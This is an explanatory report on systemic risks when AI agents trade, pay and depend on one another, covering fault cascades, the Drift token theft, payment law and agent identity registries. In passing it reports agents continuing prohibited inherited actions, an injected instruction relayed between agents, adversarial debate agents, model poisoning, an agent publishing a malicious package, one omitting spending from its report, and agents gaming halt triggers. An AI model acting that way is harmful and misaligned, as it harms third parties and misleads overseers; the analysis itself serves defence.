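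An agent can also put malicious code in a public software registry without any criminal involved. SC Media describes a Claude model that published a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, during an evaluation. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before PyPI removed it. Agents write many of the tools that other agents use. Reid and colleagues cite a study of MCP servers in which signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

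### The Salesloft Drift theft

The clearest real case of failure through a shared service is the theft of access tokens from Drift, a chat assistant owned by the software company Salesloft. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to potential customers. They also gave it tokens for their Salesforce accounts, where they kept customer records, so that it could save sales leads.

Attackers got into Salesloft's code repositories between March and June 2025, then moved on to Drift's cloud systems and took its customers' tokens. From 8 August until at least 18 August, they used the tokens to copy records from the customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Several were security companies, including Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler.

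The attack could reach all 700 organisations without any of them making a mistake of its own or passing anything to another, because each had trusted the same intermediary, Drift. The tokens were valid, so the copying of records looked like Drift's normal activity. The attackers then searched the stolen records for more credentials, which could have led to further thefts. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the records taken from its account and replaced them all.

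Identifiable tokens made the response much easier. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens at once. But Drift also connected to other services, and neither company could cancel the tokens those services had issued. A week later, Google warned customers to treat every token they had given Drift as stolen.

### Accepting another agent's work

Agents are more likely to do something prohibited when they continue another agent's work than when someone asks them to do it directly. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested this in 20 scenarios with four model configurations. On normal tasks, the agents took a prohibited action 0% to 5% of the time. When they took over a half-finished task in which a previous agent had already started a prohibited action, they continued it 40% to 95% of the time. That was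 5 to 45 percentage points more often than when someone asked for the same harmful action directly.

So p depends on how a fault arrives as well as on the agent that receives it, and a test with direct requests can badly underestimate p. Wu and colleagues used a modified model to write the unsafe beginnings, so the experiment shows that agents would continue such work, but not how often other agents would hand it to them. They also say it doesn't demonstrate a self-sustaining cascade.

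Firms may not know which agents can pass data to one another. Wu and colleagues examined public set-ups for running many agent tests in parallel and found that, in one common tool, test environments that were supposed to be separate could read each other's data by default.

The security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated the same weakness on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase and the US government, among others, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) (in Russian). One agent read a planted instruction and forwarded it as an ordinary task. The next agent carried it out because it came from a fellow agent, though it might have refused the same instruction from an outsider. Google and the security company Rapid7 have since fixed the flaws he reported to them.

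Letting several agents discuss a question is a common way to catch errors, but a persuasive agent can mislead the others. In experiments by Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (*When collaboration fails*, 2026), a single adversary in a debate between models cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points and moved more than 30% of the group towards a false answer.

Some of that loss would happen even if the adversary persuaded no other agent. If five agents each answer correctly 80% of the time and vote independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. If one of them always votes for the wrong answer, that falls 12 points to 82%. A drop of 40 points suggests the adversary also persuaded other agents. More agents would dilute one bad vote, but Kraidia and colleagues found that neither more agents nor more rounds of debate reliably helped.

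Honest agents can do the same damage. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models examined pictures of plants and discussed their diagnoses, with no adversary. Confident models persuaded others whether or not their confidence was justified. Grok-4.20 changed its answer in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three, but another model cited Grok's reasoning 324 times as the reason for switching its answer.

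### Many agents on the same model

Agents that run on the same model can fail together without any contact, as in the earlier example of 1,000 purchasing agents that share one flaw. A shared model also makes it easier for faults to spread through contact, because if one agent accepts a bad instruction, the agents it deals with that run on the same model probably will too.

Suppose n × p is 1.2 when every agent uses the same model, and agents on other models reject the fault. If a fifth of the agents switch to other models, n × p falls to 0.96 and the fault dies out. Variety helps less if the other models have the same weakness. Firms also can't easily arrange it because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a firm can't see which models its counterparties use unless a marketplace requires disclosure, and in open environments nobody can verify what is disclosed.

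A flaw can also enter the model itself. Reid and colleagues cite research in which poisoning a small part of the data used to adapt a model gave it a hidden flaw that survived later training. The resulting agents leaked confidential information more than 80% of the time. Every agent built on such a model would have the flaw, even if the organisation that built it had vetted it carefully.

### Signals that agents both read and move

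Suppose many buying agents watch the price of a server, and the supplier's software adjusts that price to demand. When the price is $100 below normal, the agents order 60 more servers than usual. The software sets each day's price $2 above normal for every order above the usual number the day before, and $2 below for every order short of it. The next day's price is therefore $120 above normal. The agents then order 72 fewer servers than usual, and the price drops to $144 below normal, so each swing is 1.2 times as large as the last.

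If the software moved the price by only $1.50 per order, the swings would shrink from $100 to $90 to $81. The threshold is again 1, but here it applies to how strongly agents respond to the signal multiplied by how strongly the signal responds to them. This figure rises when more buying agents react in the same way.

Reputation scores can behave similarly. If agents stop ordering from a supplier because its score dipped, the supplier's fixed costs may force it to cut staff and deliver late, which lowers the score further. An undeservedly good score can also last, because language models that combine reports about an agent tend to give praise more weight than criticism, according to Reid and colleagues.

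The best-documented failure of this kind is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which briefly erased about $1 trillion from the value of American shares. According to the two US market regulators, a fund manager's program was selling about $4.1 billion of share-index futures at a rate set to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The program responded to this extra volume by selling faster.

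An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 share trades made at absurd prices.

Working out what had happened took far longer, because no single record covered orders on all the exchanges, and the regulators published their account almost five months later. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty, but how much he contributed is still disputed.

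Two rules for identifying traders followed the crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the first in 2011, having proposed it three weeks before the crash. It requires anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million in a day to register for a large-trader number, which brokers keep with the trading records. The second, from 2012, required a consolidated audit trail that follows every order in American shares and options from placement to execution or cancellation and links it to the customer. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020, ten years after the crash.

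These rules help regulators find out who traded and how, but the pause is what stopped the crash. The rules wouldn't have stopped it, because the fund manager was a legitimate, identifiable firm and its program did what its users had told it to do.

### What identity adds

Identity standards help most by speeding up repair. Suppose every affected agent deals with two counterparties an hour for ten hours and has a 6% chance of passing the fault to each one. It then affects 1.2 others on average, so the fault can grow. If counterparties can trace the fault to the agent's operator and get the agent stopped after eight hours, it affects 0.96 others on average, and the fault dies out after reaching an average of 25 agents. Stopping agents three hours sooner reduces that average total to 2.5.

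In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, Tang and Saadé (2026) call for records of each agent's permissions, the origin of what it used and the conditions it ran under, so that investigators can reconstruct how decisions passed from one agent to the next. They also want others to be able to withdraw an agent's permissions when its behaviour changes.

Records of origin would also help purchasing agents recognise copies of the wrong server listing. A careful agent might check the supplier's claim of 640 GB against the reseller and the price-comparison service and find the same figure, because both copied it from the supplier. If each copy carried a signed note of its source, the agent could count all three listings as one source. Reid and colleagues recommend labels of this kind, which stay with a piece of data through every hand-off. When the supplier corrected its listing, the labels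 would also show which copies were wrong. Cancelling the sales agent's credential wouldn't correct those copies.

But identity checks would not have prevented the error in the listing, since the sales agent was honest and properly identified. Signing a tool has the same limit, because a publisher can sign a faulty tool as easily as a good one.

Signatures might even make errors spread further. If buyers check signed listings less carefully than unsigned ones, and this raises p from 4% to 6%, a fault that would have stopped after five agents can keep spreading. No study has tested this directly, but it is plausible because Wu and colleagues' agents readily continued inherited work. To prevent this, buyers would have to treat a signature as evidence of who made a claim and still check the claim.

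### Why nobody can stop agents everywhere at once

Stock markets show that a halt can work across competing platforms. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, every American stock exchange stops trading for 15 minutes. Trading stops again if the fall reaches 13%, and at 20% the market closes for the day. This works because all the exchanges follow the same index and one regulator can require them all to stop. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020.

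When agents deal across marketplaces, registries and identity providers, an error can spread without anyone noticing its scale. If 200 marketplaces each receive five faulty orders, none of them may notice anything wrong, although there are 1,000 in all. Somebody would have to combine the marketplaces' records to find the pattern, and in an open environment no operator sits between the agents to collect them.

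A halt also has to cover every place where the agents could go instead. If one marketplace suspends purchasing agents, they may order elsewhere, which moves the problem and could make it worse. Suspending a tool in one registry leaves copies in other registries working. GitHub was able to disable 73 Microsoft repositories during a second wave of malware in June 2026 because it hosted them, but it had no power over copies elsewhere.

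Even with full information, someone would have to decide when to stop and take responsibility for the cost. If a halt came in the middle of the server sale, the firm might already have paid for servers that the supplier hadn't shipped, and the two would have to work out what to do with the half-finished deal. Each operator also has a reason to wait for another to stop first, because their legal cover is unclear. Reid and colleagues warn that agents could learn to stay just below published triggers for a halt, so the triggers might have to be secret, but firms can't plan around triggers they don't know.

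Halts can also cause damage. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times under rules that regulators had introduced after the flash crash. Traders couldn't easily value a fund while some of the shares in it weren't trading, so some funds' prices fell much further than the value of their holdings. This happened even though the exchanges had one regulator and years to prepare, so a system for halting agents would probably have its own problems at first.

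The companies that host AI models have the nearest thing to a general off switch. If a fault affects every agent on one hosted model, its developer can halt those agents wherever they are trading by no longer serving the model. That would also stop any agents on the model that were still working properly, including those handling payments or customer service. It wouldn't stop agents that run on open-weight models on their owners' machines.

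A firm can limit its own agents without other organisations having to act. Reid and colleagues suggest hard caps on how fast an agent acts, how much it spends and how often it uses each tool. A firm could also cap its purchasing agent at 16 counterparties instead of 20. If a fault has a 6% chance of passing to each counterparty (p = 6%), the agent would then pass it to fewer than one of them on average. The firm loses some trade, but most of the benefit goes to companies further down the chain, so many firms will set the cap higher than those companies would like.

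## Payments, reversibility and limits on what agents may hold

A cap limits how much an agent can spend by mistake, but whether its principal can recover the money depends mostly on how the agent paid. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent pays $5,000 to a seller who never ships anything. If the agent paid by credit card, the seller will probably have to return the money. If it paid by bank transfer, the firm will probably lose the money. The firm is least likely to recover the money if the agent paid in a *stablecoin*, a digital token that its issuer aims to keep worth one dollar, because no bank or card network can reverse the payment.

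### Who can reverse a payment

The rules differ by country. In the United States they work roughly like this:

| Payment | Who can reverse it | By when | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer's credit card | The card issuer, after a dispute | 60 days from the statement by law, and often about 120 days under card networks' rules | The merchant, if the dispute succeeds |
| Transfer from a consumer's bank account | The recipient's bank, if it agrees | Usually no right to cancel once processing starts | The customer, if the agent had the login |
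| Transfer from a business account | The recipient's bank, if it agrees | Usually no right to cancel once processing starts | The business, if its bank followed the agreed security procedure |
| Stablecoin | Only the recipient, by sending the money back | No right to cancel | Whoever paid |

According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), card rules treat a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that went beyond its instructions. But a consumer can still dispute a purchase if they did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed. Goodwin expects some customers to claim a failed delivery when they merely dislike what the agent chose.

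This protection moves the loss to merchants, and it can put one out of business. A shop that takes 5,000 card orders a month might normally face 20 disputes. If a faulty shopping agent places 200 wrong orders there in one month and customers dispute half of them, the shop has 120 disputes, six times as many as usual. Goodwin notes that payment processors may penalise or drop merchants with too many disputes, so the shop could lose its ability to take cards from anyone.

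Disputes between a customer and the company that provides the agent are less settled. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight that matches every instruction but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch the connection. The customer could argue that a usable ticket was an unstated condition. Visa requires providers of agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. Customers can still sue a provider that follows these rules.

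Fraud and risk leaders disagree about who should pay. Digital Transactions (2026) cites a survey by the fraud-prevention company Darwinium in which 39% chose the AI provider, 20% the customer, 14% the merchant and 11% the bank.

### Why sharing a login removes protection

Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, protects customers well against thieves. A customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50, according to *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025). The limit rises to $500 for a customer who reports later but within 60 days of the statement showing the first unauthorised transfer. After those 60 days, the customer can lose everything the thief takes until the bank learns of the theft.

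These limits cover only unauthorised transfers. Under the definition in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it. This exception ends once the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. A customer who promptly reports that a thief used a stolen password to move $5,000 loses no more than $50, but can lose the full amount if an agent moves it by mistake with a password the customer provided.

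The definition refers to a "person", and an AI agent is not a legal person, but this probably doesn't help the customer. If the agent is a tool, the customer made the transfer, and the definition covers only transfers by somebody else. If the company running the agent is the person, the customer gave that company the login. A customer has a better argument when a fraudster hijacks the agent with planted text, because nobody gave the fraudster the login, though the bank could answer that the agent was given it.

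Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, is more worried for the banks and writes that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability under Regulation E. That seems most plausible for hijacked agents and for agents that get into an account without the customer handing over a login.

### What large banks' terms add

Banks have begun to include terms on AI agents in their contracts. An undated clause in JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* makes customers responsible for an agent's errors, including actions beyond the authority they gave it. The clause also requires agents to identify themselves, label their traffic and answer truthfully when someone asks whether they are human, and it lets the bank bar any agent it chooses.

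Since 24 November, Wells Fargo may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, according to its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for all their human delegates' actions, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits it. Bank of America's *Online Banking Service Agreement* (2026), in force since October, has an older kind of clause, which makes customers who let another person use their login responsible for all that person's transactions until they tell the bank to stop.

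These clauses change less for consumers than they appear to. Benton explains that a bank can't use a contract or a consumer's carelessness to make the consumer pay more for unauthorised transfers than Regulation E allows. The clauses therefore give the bank nothing extra when a transfer is unauthorised, and a customer who shared the login was probably liable anyway.

Firms have less protection, because Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, a business must generally honour a payment order if its bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, even if nobody authorised the order. Bank of America's small-business customers agree in advance that its procedures are reasonable. If someone hijacks the purchasing agent and it uses valid credentials to wire $20,000 to a fraudster, the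 firm most likely bears the loss.

Ordinary transfer limits may protect consumers better than the liability rules do. Bank of America normally lets a consumer send at most $3,500 a day and $10,000 a week to another customer's account by account number. If an agent starts sending money to a stranger on Monday and its owner stops it on Wednesday night, the owner can lose no more than $10,000 this way. Wire transfers and other services have their own limits.

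Customers may also find it hard to contest a loss. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) and other groups condemned Bank of America for adding an arbitration clause to its online banking agreement in May. Consumers can opt out within 60 days of first receiving it and can still use small claims courts, but businesses can't opt out. Anyone bound by the clause must bring a claim individually, which few would do over a few hundred dollars, and the arbitrators' decisions would set no precedent.

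### A $250,000 tip

The best-known mistaken payment by an agent happened outside the banking system. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reports that on 22 February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde mistakenly sent a stranger on X its entire holdings instead of a small cryptocurrency tip. An OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier, given it $50,000 and instructed it to "make no mistakes".

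The figure of about $250,000 comes from the bot's own post on X. An agent's report of its own actions is weak evidence. OpenAI's model, for example, left its spending of test cryptocurrency out of its report. Public blockchains record every transfer, so anyone can check that tokens moved, but their value is harder to establish. The bot's holdings had supposedly grown fivefold in a few days, and tokens that rise so fast often fetch much less when someone tries to sell a large amount at once. The story is therefore good evidence that an agent can empty its own wallet by mistake, but weaker evidence of how much anyone lost.

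Finder also compared five investment platforms that introduced AI trading agents for ordinary customers in 2026, and all of them put the risk of the agent's investment decisions on the customer. The insurance scheme for US brokerage accounts covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, not losses from bad trades. Robinhood limits possible losses by keeping the agent's money in a separate account that the customer funds, and Coinbase lets customers cap both the agent's capital and the size of each trade. If Lobstar Wilde's wallet had held only $500 for tips, its mistake could have cost no more than $500.

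### x402 and its real volume

x402 is a protocol that lets software pay for something as part of an ordinary web request. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a status code that the web's engineers set aside in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. Coinbase and Cloudflare developed the protocol, which launched in May 2025, and the Linux Foundation now looks after it.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes the steps. Suppose the purchasing agent needs a price history for a server model, which a data company sells for 10 cents. The agent requests the data, and the company's server replies with the code 402 and the price. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. A third party called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the payment to a blockchain and pays the network fee. The agent then receives the data. By value, 99.6% of these payments use the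 stablecoin USDC.

A fixed card fee would cost more than a 10-cent purchase, which is the main practical case for x402. Losing 10 cents to a dishonest data seller hardly matters, but small payments can add up before anyone notices. If a bug made the agent buy the same 10-cent record once a second, it would spend $17,280 in 48 hours, and a limit of $1 per payment would not stop it. Hodge points out that controls built for people miss these payments because each one is tiny and there are so many.

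x402 has handled many payments but little money. *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports a count by the analysis company Chainalysis of 138.5 million payments on one blockchain, Base, by the end of September. Hodge, of the blockchain-monitoring company TRM Labs, found about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on three blockchains since the launch, an average of about 26 cents each.

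Much of that was not trade. Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Other counts come out fairly close:

- The crypto custodian Copper puts genuine payments on Base at about $29 million, in Copper's *Opening bell*. Wallets paying themselves in a single month accounted for 44% of the total it started from.
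- Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, based on data from the analysis company Artemis, gives $15.0 million up to April 2026, excluding test payments and wash trading (people trading with themselves to inflate the numbers). This works out at about 14 cents a payment, although Visa describes the average as a fraction of a cent.
- A later estimate from the same two companies is $19 million, with roughly 4,000 wallets responsible for about 90% of the spending, according to The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M*.

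Monthly x402 payment volume fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, according to Artemis figures cited in CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*.

It is harder to tell how much of this comes from AI agents, because a scheduled script leaves the same record on the blockchain. Hodge's loose test counted payers whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount. The strict test also required them to keep this up for months, and either to appear in a public registry of agents or to pay more than one seller. Of the $25.6 million, 7.5% passed the loose test and 0.6% passed the strict one, or about $1.9 million and $150,000 over 16 months. Hodge notes that these figures may be too low, because an agent that always buys the same thing at the same price looks like a script. But even ten times the higher figure would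 be far too little to threaten a payment system.

### What two pilots leave to people

The Visa and Hyundai Card pilots that test how to recognise agents also show how much authority companies are willing to give them. In the pilot by Visa, BILL and Billtrust, agents start and complete payments of approved invoices, so before an agent acts, somebody has already decided that the buyer owes the money.

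Hyundai Card's agent had a little more discretion, because it could request currency trades whenever its euro account in Frankfurt needed them. But Hyundai Card wrote and controlled the signed mandate that set the limits. If the mandate allowed trades of up to €100,000, for instance, an €80,000 request could go through automatically, while a €150,000 request would be refused or held for human review. The first phase tested only one agent dealing with one other. Daly reports that J.P. Morgan's Kinexys plans to test one agent dealing with many.

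The companies in both pilots already had agreements with one another, so they could probably resolve a mistaken payment between themselves. Lev Brodsky of FinteqHub told Daly that humans will need to approve agents' payments in advance until payment systems can routinely recognise agents.

### Rules that would limit a loss

Return to the firm that gives its purchasing agent $20,000. This time, a fraudulent seller's web page persuades the agent to order four servers at $5,000 each. The agent pays in stablecoins at noon, 1 p.m., 2 p.m. and 3 p.m., and the firm notices at 5 p.m. Without any safeguards it loses the full $20,000. Each of these rules would have reduced the loss, at some cost to honest traders:

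| Rule | What the firm loses | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can spend at most $5,000 a day | $5,000 | Honest orders above $5,000 need a person's approval |
| Payments take 24 hours to clear | Nothing | Honest sellers wait a day, and the rule fails if the firm notices later |
| The marketplace holds a $4,000 deposit from each seller | $16,000 | Small sellers have to tie up money |
| Insurance covers losses above $2,000 | $2,000, plus premiums | Many claims may arrive at once |
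| Someone freezes the seller's account at 5 p.m., after it has withdrawn the first three payments | $15,000 | Someone needs the power to freeze it, and may freeze an honest seller's account by mistake |

A spending cap is the easiest control to adopt because the firm can set one on its own. The cap has to cover everything the agent and its copies spend, including small payments. Goodwin recommends pausing for a person's approval when the merchant is unusual, the amount is atypical or the payment method is new. Any of these checks could have stopped the first order, which a daily cap alone would have allowed.

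A clearance delay protects a firm only if it spots the fraud before the payment clears. If this firm had noticed only when the servers failed to arrive two weeks later, it would have lost all the money. Delay is also a poor fit for x402, where the agent needs its 10-cent record immediately, so a cap on total spending works better there.

Caps and insurance also affect systemic risk differently. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms whose agents all fail in the same month, a $5,000 cap would cut the combined loss from $20 million to $5 million. Insurance would leave the loss at $20 million and move $18 million of it to the insurer, which might not be able to pay. So it makes sense to require caps first and insure what remains.

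The firm could also limit how much money its agent holds. If the agent's wallet never contains more than $2,000 and the firm tops it up after reviewing recent purchases, a thief who steals the wallet's key gets at most $2,000. The limit would also keep the agent from building up money of its own.

### Agents that earn money and reinvest it

An agent that earns money could rent a better model or more computing power, earn more with it and reinvest again, which might widen an early lead. For example, two trading agents might start with $1,500 and $1,000, each earning 2% a month until it has $2,000, enough to rent a model that earns 4%. The first reaches $2,000 after 15 months and the second after about three years. By then the first has roughly $4,600, more than twice as much as the second, compared with 1.5 times as much at the start.

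In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect an economy of agents to emerge without anyone planning it, with money and shocks passing freely between it and the human economy. They worry that people with more capable agents could then get better deals, which would widen inequality. As one remedy, they consider giving each user's agent the same starting budget in a currency reserved for agents. In Zhu and colleagues' bargaining experiments, weaker models got worse prices from a stronger one, which supports part of this concern.

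The two-agent example assumes that better models keep finding profitable trades. If many agents rent the same model, competition will shrink the extra 2%. Most agents also work for a principal who owns the profits and can withdraw them, so the accumulated wealth usually belongs to a person or company. The harder case is an agent that gathers as much money as possible, either because a criminal told it to or without being told. Hadfield and colleagues think that this accumulation could happen too quickly for today's regulators to oversee, and that agent payment protocols do nothing about it. By Hodge's figures, it isn't visible yet in x402, where agents move only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month between them.

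### Restricting payment access and the pull of cryptocurrency

Hadfield and colleagues discuss limiting agents' access to payment systems. Agents would have to pass compliance checks before making transactions, rules would restrict the kinds they could make, and banks would have procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. They also give the main objection, that strict limits could push agents into cryptocurrency, which has no identity checks, low barriers to entry, little oversight and no way to reverse a payment.

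The strength of this objection depends on what the agent wants to buy. An agent buying office furniture gains little from cryptocurrency if the seller wants dollars. But x402 sellers offer data, AI services and computing, which an agent would need to become more capable. Restrictions on bank accounts would therefore be least effective against the agents that most worry Hadfield and colleagues.

The company that issues the cryptocurrency USDC can block an address from moving its coins, so an agent's savings in USDC could be frozen. The agent could switch to a cryptocurrency without an issuer, but its savings would then fluctuate in value. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI developers train their models to refuse cryptocurrency payments unless a person has explicitly asked for them. This would affect most agents that run on commercial models, but would do little about an open-weight model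 whose owner has trained the refusal away.

Investors in blockchain companies see the openness of these systems as an advantage. *The missing infrastructure for AI agents*, published by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that agents need portable identities and a public record of payments, and that blockchains can supply both. The firm profits if agents pay this way. The article also says card processors struggle to accept sellers with little more than a server and a price list, and no website or legal entity, because a processor bears part of each seller's risk. With stablecoins, any developer can start charging without a processor's approval.

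The argument about small payments is sound, and Visa accepts it too, despite its interest in cards. The argument about identity is weaker. Hodge found that most participants don't use the public registries where people can claim ownership of an agent's address, and nobody verifies the claims. A blockchain can show the firm which address took its $20,000, but not whom to sue. A buyer is also least likely to recover its money from a seller with no legal entity.

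a16z crypto is at least candid about the market's size. It estimates that x402 handled about $1.6 million a month after filtering, against a widely reported $24 million. Even the lower figure is more than ten times what Hodge's loose test attributes to agents in an average month, apparently because a16z crypto counts whatever remains after filtering as agents' payments.

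## What shared standards would fix, and at what cost

Victims must identify a company before they can sue it, and anonymous servers, false names and cryptocurrency payments make that difficult. Hadfield and colleagues describe a design that would make agents traceable without exposing everyone who uses one. The 25 participants in their August 2026 workshop developed the design over two days.

### A registry of pseudonyms

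The firm would first register its purchasing agent with a third-party registry, which links the agent to a legal person, here the firm, and issues a *pairwise pseudonymous identifier*. A stranger can learn nothing about the owner from the identifier, but the registry can look the owner up. In login systems that already use such identifiers, "pairwise" means that each website gets a different one for the same user, so that websites can't match their records. If the registry followed the same rule, the supplier and the freight company would know the purchasing agent by different identifiers.

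The firm also files the agent's profile, which identifies the principal, states the scope of the agent's authority, and includes a "bill of materials". This lists the AI models behind the agent, the evaluations run on them, and the agent's provider. A neutral third party can hold the sensitive parts of the profile in escrow.

Each counterparty then decides how much to check. For the purchasing agent, it might go like this:

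- **A $30 box of cables, paid by card:** the supplier ignores identity altogether.
- **A $900 network switch on 30 days' credit:** the supplier asks the registry whether the identifier exists. The answer tells it that somebody is responsible for the agent, but not who.
- **$18,000 of servers:** the supplier asks whether the agent's authority covers this order and who granted it.
- **A bank account in the agent's name:** the bank insists on knowing the firm.

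A supplier can estimate which orders justify an identity check. Suppose 0.5% of unidentified buyers never pay, and a check that would screen them out costs $2 in fees and delay. The check pays for itself on orders above $400.

A live query would also have caught the outdated spending limit in the earlier dispute over an $18,000 order, if the firm had updated the agent's profile. The registry could keep the limit private by answering only yes or no. But it couldn't show whether the agent had already spent its budget elsewhere unless every supplier reported its sales, and those reports would create a detailed record of the firm's purchases.

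If the agent malfunctions and reserves all of the supplier's stock, at a cost of $100,000, the supplier can take the identifier from the reservations to court, and the court can order the escrow holder to name the firm. Under the design, the holder discloses only what due process requires. In the earlier example, the operator had a financial reason to buy a $500 safeguard once victims could trace one harm in four, so a registry wouldn't have to work perfectly to change that decision.

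A registry that disclosed a firm's name only by court order would do less for people with small losses, who won't go to court to learn it. But the registry could forward their complaints to the firm without identifying it, and count them, so that many small losses showed up as one problem.

Existing standards may be enough for issuing identifiers and answering queries, as Hadfield and colleagues expect. Disclosure is harder across borders, because a Brazilian supplier might have to persuade a court in Singapore to reveal a Canadian firm's identity. The design also doesn't specify who would run the registries or which of them a supplier should trust.

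### Who could vouch for an agent in late 2026

Companies, governments and international bodies are all working on parts of an answer, but none yet gives the purchasing agent a credential that an unfamiliar supplier in another country would probably recognise.

Industry has moved quickly on logins and payments. FIDO Alliance (2026), which is also developing payment specifications, announced a working group in April on how agents sign in. Members from Amazon, Google and the identity company Okta chair the group, according to a FIDO Alliance summary. The group aims to let people delegate tasks to an agent without handing over a password, and withdraw that permission later. FIDO Alliance acknowledges in *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* that there is still no consistent way to verify what a user intended, and that trust frameworks for agents don't exist yet.

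Meta and Sierra published draft 0.1 of the Poppy protocol in October, according to Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026). A business using Poppy publishes the address where agents should connect, verifies the agent making a request and issues a session that only that agent can use. The login company Descope already sells tools for it. Agents don't have to register in advance, which makes Poppy easy to adopt but also means that an agent can be recognised even if no legal person has agreed to answer for it.

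China has gone furthest towards a national system for identifying agents. In June it released seven documents on connecting agents, written with help from more than 70 companies. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026) explains that registration providers verify each agent, give it a unique code and issue its credentials, and can later suspend or revoke its registration. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact. The documents are guidance for now, but China's standards agency plans to make the identity codes mandatory after pilots, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026). SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European organisations, warns that any agent operating in China may then need a Chinese identifier.

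A rule of one code per agent would be hard to apply to software that a firm can copy, because the provider would have to verify and retire a code for every short-lived copy.

Estonia scaled back its plan for AI agent identities as officials worked on it. In June the prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed digital identities for agents acting for people, companies or organisations, with controls such as a spending limit (Estonian Government, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, 2026). By September the government had ruled out personal identification codes for agents and said that people would remain responsible for the agents (ERR News, *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*). In August Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, had described the plan as a modest extension of systems that Estonia already uses to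 delegate authority between people (*Built for Delegation*, 2026).

The bill now creates a voluntary "agent code". At first, only private individuals could register, and only one agent each, so the firm's purchasing agent would be left out. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism and called the draft dangerous, according to ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous*. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that registering agents is useless unless they can also authenticate or sign as securely as an Estonian can with an ID card. No tool for this exists yet. The minister in charge, Liina Vahtras, replied that the law creates an option and obliges nobody, so the state can drop the idea with little loss if the technology doesn't work.

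Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia's Code for AI* that the cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. A separate €1 million project, running until April 2028, is studying how public services can check what an agent may do, according to RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*. Estonia has excellent digital identity for its residents and still has to work this out, so other countries will probably take longer.

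The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, is trying to keep national schemes compatible. Its focus group on trust and identity started in July with the support of 54 governments. The group's terms of reference exclude agent protocols, AI governance and the content of national digital IDs. It writes reports and specifications that other groups may turn into standards. One of those groups is the ITU group responsible for X.509, the certificate format behind HTTPS. The focus group scheduled its first in-person meeting in Paris for 30 November and 1 December, followed by meetings in Geneva in January and Dubai in May. Debora Comparin, who co-chairs it, wants to avoid repeating the history of human digital identity, which still works poorly across borders, according to Biometric Update.

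For sales between companies, the verifiable Legal Entity Identifier may be the best starting point. The foundation that runs the LEI system approves issuers, an issuer certifies a company, and further credentials linked to the company's certify the roles of its staff. The head of procurement could sign the purchasing agent's grant with a role credential, and the supplier could check the whole chain back to the foundation. The main drawback is that few companies have even an ordinary LEI.

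*Decentralised identifiers* need no central registrar. An agent's operator creates a pair of keys and an identifier, and anyone can check that they are dealing with the same key-holder as before. To show which company it is, the operator needs a credential from an issuer that the supplier trusts. Reid and colleagues consider the technical standards mature and the lack of such an issuer the main obstacle. They add that decentralised systems handle revocation by making credentials expire quickly, which is inconvenient for agents that run for months.

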